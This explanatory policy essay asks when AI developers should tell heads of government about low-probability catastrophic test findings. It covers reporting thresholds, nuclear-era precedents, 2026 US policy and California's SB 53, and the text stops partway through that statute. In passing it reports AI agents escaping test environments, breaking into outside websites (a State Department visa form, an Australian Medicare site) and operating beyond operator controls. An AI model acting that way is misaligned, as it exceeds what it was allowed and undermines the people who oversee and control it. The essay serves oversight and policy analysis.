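# When AI developers must tell heads of government about low-probability catastrophic findings

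## What a catastrophic finding is and who stands between a laboratory and a head of government

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Sometimes the tests point to a small, uncertain chance of catastrophe before anything has gone wrong. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether a head of government, such as the US president or the British prime minister, should be told of such a result. They also disagree about how likely the catastrophe must be before the leader is told, who should tell them and whether anyone should have a duty to do so.

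The question became practical in 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The administration officially calls AI "super intelligence". Within two weeks the task force's leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

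### Findings, incidents and near misses

A finding is evidence, or someone's assessment, that a catastrophe is possible, whether or not anything has happened. An incident is an event in which people come to harm, thieves copy a model, or a model acts outside its permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident or caused harm but did not. Catastrophe here means harm on a very large scale, which California's AI reporting law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

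Before the limited release of Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior officials on what it had found the model could do in attack and defense, a company official told the Miami Herald. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury. The two officials wanted to be sure that banks knew of possible future risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

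An incident followed in July, when OpenAI's systems, using hundreds of coordinated AI agents, affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the incident deepened officials' fears of models operating outside human control. It would be a near miss if an engineer discovered that a supposedly sealed test environment had been connected to the internet for a week, but the model inside had never used the connection.

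Published definitions differ on where these lines fall. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm. It uses "AI hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and uses "issue" for a dangerous condition that has not yet produced an event. A law that required developers to report "incidents" would therefore cover the open internet connection only under Wei and Heim's definition, and would not cover a test result alone under either definition.

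A reporting rule can have a harm-based trigger, which applies only once harm has occurred, or a risk-based trigger, which applies when the chance of harm rises. If AI resembles medicine, a harm-based trigger misses most of the available warnings. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, also recommends that policymakers weigh predictions, simulations and adversarial testing alongside observed harms.

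### A small probability and weak evidence

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difficulty, tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model already used inside the company will cause a catastrophe within a year. Some of the testers think the true figure is much higher, and others think the result comes from an oddity of the laboratory setup.

It is uncertain whether the catastrophe would happen, and also whether the testers' estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right. With a ticket in a fair raffle of 1,000 tickets, only the outcome is uncertain, because anyone can count the tickets. The testers have weaker evidence that the probability is small. They rely on a limited number of test runs, some assumptions about how closely real work resembles the tests, and their own judgment about how far a bad action would spread before someone stopped it.

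Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why the distinction matters most when the stakes are high and the stated probability is low. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its main argument is correct. To get the overall probability, one has to add the case in which the argument is wrong:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

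Suppose testers estimate the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance their reasoning is sound, and that if it is flawed the real chance is 1 in 50. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, or about 1 in 345, and more than two thirds of it comes from the possibility of error. If a flaw instead meant there was no danger at all, the overall chance would be 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. With these numbers, doubt about the reasoning can nearly triple the testers' estimate but can cut it by no more than a tenth. The 1 in 50 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

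The 10% chance of error is less arbitrary. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, although such flaws do not always overturn a conclusion. The same work applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that the upper bound on the collider's risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment was wrong.

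A leader would also respond differently to the two uncertainties. If the 1 in 1,000 were as solid as the raffle odds, the leader would only have to decide whether to accept the risk. If the evidence is thin, more testing may change the number, so it may be sensible to order that testing first and restrict the model in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that thin evidence is no reason to disregard a probability. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from expert judgment, but decision-makers have to work with them because doing nothing is also a choice.

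*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of sources and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive's lowest category of likelihood, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%, so the invented finding, at 0.1%, falls below the scale. Senior officials were confused when analysts put likelihood and confidence in one sentence, according to a paper from National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff.

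### Inside the company

The invented finding begins with a researcher who sees something odd in the test records. The researcher may have good reasons to delay reporting it, such as checking for a software fault or repeating the run, and may never report it if they decide a fault explains everything. Fear may also keep them from reporting it. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, name fear of identification and reprisal as a primary reason people do not file reports, and note that this fear persists even when reporting is anonymous.

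The safety team then has to summarize the testers' disagreement in a sentence that a busy executive will read. It can report the range of estimates, or it can average them and leave out that one tester thinks the danger is far greater. The company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them, also affects what the team passes on, because there is no obvious way to report a result that fits none of the dangers it lists. Employees are already using the model, so asking for another month of tests, which is often reasonable, carries a risk here. If the estimate is right and the risk is spread evenly over the year, each week of waiting carries about a 1 in 52,000 chance of catastrophe. If the pessimistic testers are right, the chance is considerably higher.

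The chief executive and the board decide whether to report the finding outside the company. They know that disclosure could delay a product, alarm investors or bring in regulators, and they can have lawyers narrow the wording until it barely sounds alarming. The board may never see the matter if the chief executive does not raise it. Car makers offer a precedent. Wei and Heim recount that manufacturers responded to vague US requirements for handing over documents on safety defects by denying that defects existed and answering investigators in confusing language. In one case the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems at issue.

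A chief executive can also get a finding to a head of government faster by meeting senior officials close to the leader. Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, in April 2026, and Mythos was among the topics, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### From the agency to the leader's office

A finding reported through the formal route goes to an agency. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that a government recipient needs secure handling of sensitive information, the technical skill to interpret it, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence. An agency short of skill may treat the 1 in 1,000 estimate as one more worrying report, and one short of authority can do little except pass it on. Wei and Heim warn that a very low reporting threshold can overwhelm an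 agency with reports of doubtful use, and that regulators sometimes have reason not to invite reports that might reflect badly on them.

American agencies had gaps in staffing in 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose staff took part in the Mythos briefings, shares responsibility with the Treasury and the National Security Agency for setting up classified tests of AI models. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the number of specialists advising top officials on the science of biological risks had also dwindled, and that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. A finding about biological weapons could therefore reach the White House when nobody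 there was able to explain it.

Governments can also delay each other's access to information. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had made sure US systems were secure, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If those models had carried the hypothetical risk, a British prime minister who relied on the testers would have learned of it later than the US government.

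A minister, a national security adviser or a chief of staff stands between the agency and the leader. These officials control the leader's time, choose what goes into a briefing and decide which colleague's objection to include with it. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles coordinated the departments that dealt with AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. On November 6, 2026, Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026, *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*). A company whose emergency plans depended on her would have had to remake them immediately.

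A company may take a warning to an official who is not formally responsible for the issue. When Amazon was concerned about safety issues at Anthropic, its point of contact was Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One source told Axios that companies trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". Companies can pass on a finding quickly through an official they trust, but this favors those that already know a cabinet secretary.

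A single adviser can also change what the president does with the advice. In May 2026 the White House AI adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to drop a planned executive order that would have put AI models through extended government review, which surprised and angered Wiles and Bessent. The two later pressed Trump to sign a reduced version. This account comes from unnamed officials. Raw Story took it from a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also published as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The dispute then passed to the Super Intelligence Force, whose task *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described as reconciling bitterly divided factions in the Cabinet.

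The head of government, at the end of the chain, can act on the warning, ask for a second opinion or set it aside. Reporting to an agency, reporting to the executive branch and telling the leader in person are different acts, so it matters which one "telling the government" refers to in a given source. CISA staff may know of a finding that the Treasury secretary has never heard of, and the Treasury secretary may know of one that nobody has told the president about.

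### Threshold, channel and obligation

Disputes about the invented finding involve the notification threshold and the channel. The notification threshold is the probability, severity or strength of evidence at which someone must be told. A rule might set a fixed probability or use a formula that lowers the required probability as the possible harm grows. It must also specify whose estimate counts when the testers disagree. The channel is the route the finding takes, including everyone who can stop or alter it.

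Obligation covers who must report a finding and what binds them to do so. The duty can come from a statute or from a company's promise in its own safety framework. Political pressure can also create a duty, but a less binding one. Trump called the accord that AI chief executives signed in September 2026 "morally binding", Stan reports, and the Super Intelligence Force planned a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems. However, the force's first official meeting, in October, discussed no new laws or rules.

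There are four competing views on how a government should learn of a catastrophic finding. Supporters of direct notification want the developer to tell the head of government, so that nobody in between can withhold or weaken the warning. Supporters of agency reporting want developers to report events that the law defines in advance to specialists who can assess them. Others would let developers decide what to share and when, arguing that developers know their own models best. Advocates of an insider route want employees and outside evaluators to be able to contact the government themselves, in case the company's leaders choose to say nothing.

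## The view that the head of government should be told directly

Supporters of direct notification think developers should tell the leader about a finding even if an agency also receives it. They argue that only an elected leader is entitled to accept a catastrophic risk for a whole population, that only the leader has all the powers needed to respond, and that officials soften bad news as they pass it up. Much of their case comes from writing about nuclear weapons, and some of the writers they draw on don't go as far as arguing for a duty to tell the leader.

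### Who may accept a risk for everyone

A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation if the patient consents. Nobody can ask a whole country to consent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a model running inside a company, so people leave such choices to a government they can vote out. A chief executive has no mandate from voters and gains from the model, while strangers bear most of the risk. On this argument, a company that keeps the finding to itself and keeps running the model has accepted the risk on everyone else's behalf.

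The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to the American physicists who checked during the Second World War whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he wrote that it was arguably not for "a single nation (let alone a handful of scientists)" to decide whether the checks were thorough enough. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the physicists had a motive to find the weapon safe because it would help their country. A developer's safety team may work under similar pressure when its employer wants to keep using the model.

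Ord's sentence applies to a president almost as much as to the scientists, because if one nation may not decide for humanity, its leader may not either. Ord suggests a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group of scientists to redo the analysis, but he does not propose that a leader must be told. An argument for direct notification has to add that a national leader is the best substitute available while no international body can decide. That is plausible for a danger confined to one country, but less plausible for a model that could do harm anywhere.

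Ord also discusses the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several parties can each take a risky step alone. Even if most of them think the step is a mistake, the most optimistic one takes it. If six developers found the same warning sign and five stopped, the sixth would still expose everyone to the risk by continuing. A head of government who heard from all six could compare their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues, who named the problem, recommend using the median estimate or holding a vote.

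In March 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi argued over whether to publish work on the nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. The agreement did not bind anyone else, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published its own results in *Nature* that spring. Similarly, if a president pooled the judgments of American developers, the resulting decision would not bind foreign ones.

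The argument from political authority does not clearly single out the head of government. Legislators are elected too, and a prime minister normally holds office only with their support. The reasons for telling the leader before the legislature are practical, namely speed and secrecy. The argument fails where the leader has no democratic mandate. It would have failed for Hitler, because the people at risk had no say in the matter. Ord quotes Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given no final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control. According to Speer, Hitler was not pleased by the possibility of an uncontrolled reaction, but sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

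### The leader's powers and the officials in between

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about powers in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series on the future of AI. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and expected control to pass to something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons. The essays are more about who should run such a project than who should be told of a test result, but someone with final authority over a dangerous system needs to know what its builders have found.

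Several American agencies shared responsibility for the response in 2026. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA were to decide which models deserved review, the Commerce Department managed the reviews, a Pentagon official was designing a system for incident reports, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two of the developers. Only the president could both direct most of these bodies and call another head of government. This argument for telling the head of government directly is weaker in Britain, where acts of Parliament usually give legal powers to individual ministers. A prime minister can press or replace those ministers but often cannot exercise their powers directly.

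The history of the atomic bomb includes a clear example of an official blocking important information. In 1941 Britain sent the United States its MAUD report, which set out the most advanced work then available on how to build a bomb. Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, filed the report without showing it to the committee's scientists. By Ord's account, he kept it from them for five months. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, eventually flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

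In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear war planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had kept their basic plan for nuclear war from civilian leaders, including the secretary of defense. In 1961 he drafted a question asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China, and the White House sent it to the chiefs in President Kennedy's name. Ellsberg expected them to have no figure, but they soon answered that 275 million people would die, rising to 325 million within six months of the attack. The estimate was for a plan rather than an uncertain risk, but the case shows that an institution can hold an estimate of catastrophe without the leader's staff knowing it exists. It also shows that the ordinary channel worked once someone asked the right question in the president's name.

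But reaching the leader is not always enough. Albert Einstein and Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939 and won his support. Roosevelt then depended on the committee Briggs led, which Ord calls badly run and resource-poor, and it did little with the work for about three years. Oliphant got the work moving by going to another physicist, Ernest Lawrence, and both argued for it in Washington. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the project as in the three before. A president who received an AI finding would also need a competent agency to act on it.

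### Overload, politics and favored companies

Wei and Heim's warning that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm an agency applies even more strongly to one person. Suppose that six developers each bring the president one finding a month, and that each finding independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The president would hear 288 warnings in a four-year term. The chance that at least one finding leads to a catastrophe during the term is 1 − 0.999^288, or about 25%. About three in four presidents would therefore hear almost 300 warnings and see no catastrophe. They might well conclude that the warnings were worthless, even though every estimate was correct.

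Even if no single finding looks urgent, the findings together could amount to a 25% chance of catastrophe in one term, which is plainly the president's business. The president could be told immediately only about findings above a high threshold, and get a regular briefing on the combined risk of the rest. This would reduce interruptions while keeping the president informed of the total risk. But specialists would have to set the threshold and add up the risks, which would bring back some of the intermediaries that direct notification was meant to bypass.

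Officials could also use a scientific estimate against their political opponents once it reaches a leader's office. "There's nothing that's not political in this town," Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi. Bessent and Wiles had been encouraging some oversight of AI, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of slowing development or of rules that would reduce competition. A finding that helped one side would give the other a reason to attack the testers, and a company aware of this might choose its wording to suit whichever side was winning.

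Supporters can answer that agencies also work for the president, so politics could influence how an agency handles a finding too. Sending the same written finding to the agency's specialists and a legislative committee would be a more useful protection, because nobody could then quietly change it. But sharing it with more people makes it harder to keep secret, which matters if the finding describes a new way to attack hospitals or power stations.

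Personal access to the leader also favors large companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were in the room when the administration presented its arrangement for reviewing new models in August 2026. Smaller and open-source developers feared that the rules would push customers toward "government-approved" models from the leading firms. A company with direct access to the president could also exaggerate a danger to win rules that its rivals could not afford to follow. One reply is that informal access already exists, as Amazon's use of Bessent showed, and that a formal duty with one procedure for everyone would at least give small developers a way to reach the leader. The leader's staff might still respond to Google more quickly than to a small developer.

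A leader might also misuse what a developer reports. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warned that a head of state could use advanced AI to seize power illegally. A leader who is told that a model can break into well-defended networks learns of a safety risk and also of a weapon. This is a serious objection to telling the leader alone, but it has much less force if the developer tells the legislature or an independent agency at the same time.

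### The June 2026 order on testing before release

In 2026 the US executive branch began to ask developers for earlier access and faster reports, but mostly for agencies and officials below the president. In May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a planned executive order, the one Sacks persuaded Trump to drop. Companies that joined its voluntary framework would have had to notify the government before major releases, and could have shared advanced models with agencies for up to 90 days, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

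On June 2 Trump signed a reduced version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its general purpose as protecting government systems against attacks that use AI and working with companies on AI security. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, they also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

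The companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House in August, and the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan pieced together its contents from the order, press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. The NSA director decides which models are covered. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but the person familiar with the briefing said neither term had been clearly defined. Curi reports that by October the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

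This arrangement is poorly suited to the hypothetical finding about a model that employees already use. The review is timed to a release, and the company may not plan to release the model for months or at all. The order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a danger involving biology might not affect whether a model is covered. One reported provision would help by limiting employees' access to a model during the review, but it applies only after the company has chosen to submit the model. Every recipient named in these accounts is an agency or an official below the president.

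Critics of the framework objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted oversight to sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Outsiders would find it even harder to question a system in which developers spoke privately to the president.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

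On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

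Under the accord, each company is to set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and making sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

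The four layers, as Mascellino summarizes them, do not require a company to notify an agency, the White House or the president. The reports go to the board committee. This could still help with the hypothetical finding, because the safety team and the auditors could reach directors if the chief executive preferred to say nothing. The directors would then decide whether to tell the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Stan reports that it has no penalties or timeline.

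Those present understood the accord differently. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump praised "tremendous self-policing", Amodei called the accord "a start", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, took a middle position, saying that self-regulation can be effective but needs collaboration with the government and others.

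Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe securities law gives reports to boards legal weight. A listed company that misled investors about a serious danger could face lawsuits and action by regulators. But the law protects investors against misleading information about their investment, and a company can often warn them in general terms. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement would be equally true whether or not a specific test had produced an alarming result. OpenAI had postponed its share listing, so it did not yet face the regular disclosure rules for public companies.

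### The Super Intelligence Force and its October demand

The Super Intelligence Force is closer to the president than an ordinary agency. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael and Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Stan, it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget. A warning given to the Force could therefore reach the president in one or two steps, though one of them could be the chief of staff.

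Ferguson's role creates a conflict for the companies. The FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. If either company reports a finding to the Force, it is also telling one of its investigators, and its lawyers may want to read the report before the company sends it.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Kupor expects the Force to send the president recommendations when its work ends. A general report on AI risk may teach a president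 a good deal, but it can't replace being told promptly that a company has found a specific danger.

The Force had demanded notification before that first meeting. On October 9 Anthropic told the Force about earlier incidents in which its models had misused outside systems, including a visa application form on a State Department website. The Force's leaders responded with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints in full. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and must repair any harm. They called notification and repair "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

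The legal basis for this is thin. The statement cites no statute or regulation. It refers to the government's duty to protect its systems and the public, and to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies, which appears to mean the accord. Under the accord's four layers, reports go to company boards. A US president also needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose a duty on a private company, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

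In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The requirement covered some findings as well as incidents, but the results went to an executive department rather than to the president personally. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (November 30, 2026) that no US federal law clearly required companies to report "breakouts", cases in which AI agents escape their limits.

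Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. Michael later vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such a threat may work without a reporting law, because a developer that sells its models abroad has much to lose. It is also unpredictable, because a company cannot look up the penalty for staying silent, and officials could punish one company for a delay they overlooked in another. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

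The demand covers incidents but does not mention findings. The leaders did not define "incident", but they were responding to things models had already done, and they asked for repairs to damage. A company with the hypothetical test result could reasonably say that nothing had happened yet and there was nothing to repair. A cautious company might report the result anyway, but the text gives it little reason to think it must.

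A week later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that goes further. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A test in which the model bypassed its restrictions might count. The testers' estimate of 1 in 1,000 probably would not, because it is not an event.

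Neither the October statement nor the guidance, as Hoefer describes it, requires anyone to tell the president. The guidance provides for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The statement calls for Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public", but doesn't name an office to receive future reports. The Force answers to Trump, so its leaders could tell him anything they thought important, and they may well do so. But the decision would be theirs, and supporters of direct notification distrust intermediaries of this kind.

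At the October 15 meeting, Michael was assigned to build the Force's planned early-warning system. Stan reports that it will also cover jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and unspecified "other issues", so Michael could choose to include findings. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building the machinery. The Force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

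### When the danger crosses borders

The people most exposed to a dangerous model may live in countries whose leaders hear nothing about it. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then sent an email to a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The incident had already affected a government website, so OpenAI would presumably have taken even longer to report a low-probability finding.

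Which leaders a developer should tell depends on the reason for telling them directly. If only a population's own leader may accept a risk on its behalf, every leader whose people are exposed has a claim to know, and for a model connected to the internet that could be nearly all of them. If the purpose is to reach someone with the power to act, the leader of the developer's home country should hear first, because that government has the most control over the company. A rule could combine the two by requiring the company to tell its own government and that government to warn the others.

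Governments have reasons to break such a rule. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers shows that even allies may have to wait, and a rival state that is warned about a hacking capability learns that the capability exists. A similar problem arose during the Second World War, when the physicist Niels Bohr hoped to prevent an arms race by bringing the Soviet Union into the bomb project as a partner. He persuaded Roosevelt that the idea had promise, but Churchill blocked it. Ord argues that openness would have given away relatively little because Soviet spies already had the secrets, though Roosevelt and Churchill did not know that when they had to decide.

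The United States and China took a step toward sharing warnings in September 2026, when Washington announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents after a summit (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The word "incidents" is as unclear here as in the Force's demand, since a government could decide that it doesn't cover a worrying test result. A channel between governments also doesn't help if a developer never tells its own government about a finding.

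The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a more developed model. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only on April 28, after monitors at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention that September. It applies when a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur" in an accident that may affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each state names a contact point to receive these notices.

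This trigger comes earlier than a purely harm-based one, because a state must give notice while a release is only likely, but an accident must already have happened. A calculation that a working reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that year would not be enough, and neither would the equivalent finding about an AI model. The duty also falls on states, not on the companies that run reactors, and it ends once the contact points have been notified. Each government decides whether its president or prime minister is told. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union comes somewhat nearer to telling the leader. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to use the hotline between the two capitals for urgent messages.

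An AI convention modeled on the 1986 one would be harder to enforce. Radiation drifts across borders, and the Swedish monitors could detect it without help from Moscow. A test result inside a company leaves no trace abroad, so a government could keep quiet about one with little reason to fear that its neighbors would find out.

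## The view that defined events should go to a specialist agency

Under the 1986 nuclear convention, warnings go to contact points, not to presidents. Supporters of agency reporting want a similar system for AI. The law would list the events that a developer must report, and specialists at a named agency would check each report and pass the important ones upward. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws. Most of their rules apply only after an incident, so a developer with the hypothetical 1 in 1,000 finding would often have no duty to report it promptly, or at all.

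### Why specialists should hear first

A president can do little to check the 1 in 1,000 estimate, but an agency with its own testers can ask for the test records, repeat the experiment and find out why some of the company's testers think the danger is greater. The agency also receives reports from several companies, so its staff might notice that two of them have seen the same odd behavior.

Checking also shortens the list that reaches the leader. In the earlier example, six developers gave a president 288 warnings in one term. Suppose 20 of those warnings reflect a dangerous tendency in a model and the other 268 come from oddities of the laboratory setup. If the agency confirms 90% of the real dangers and mistakenly confirms 5% of the rest, the president hears about 31 warnings, of which 18 are real. But the agency also dismisses two real dangers, and the president may never hear of them.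 These figures are invented, but any agency that filters warnings will make both kinds of mistake.

Specialist agencies can sometimes act without the head of government. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which shut down US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. After the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, about 56 hours passed before the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation. The aviation agency could act quickly because it already had the power to ground planes. California's and New York's AI reporting rules don't give the office that receives reports the power to switch off a model, so in an emergency its staff would have to find someone who could.

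Written rules are also easier to enforce than a demand like the Super Intelligence Force's, which cited no statute. If a law sets a 72-hour deadline, a company's lawyers know when a report is late, and a court can fine the company. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

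A fixed list can still go out of date. The laws in California and New York cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would have no duty to report. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

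### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, and a California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" by comparison. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments.

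According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
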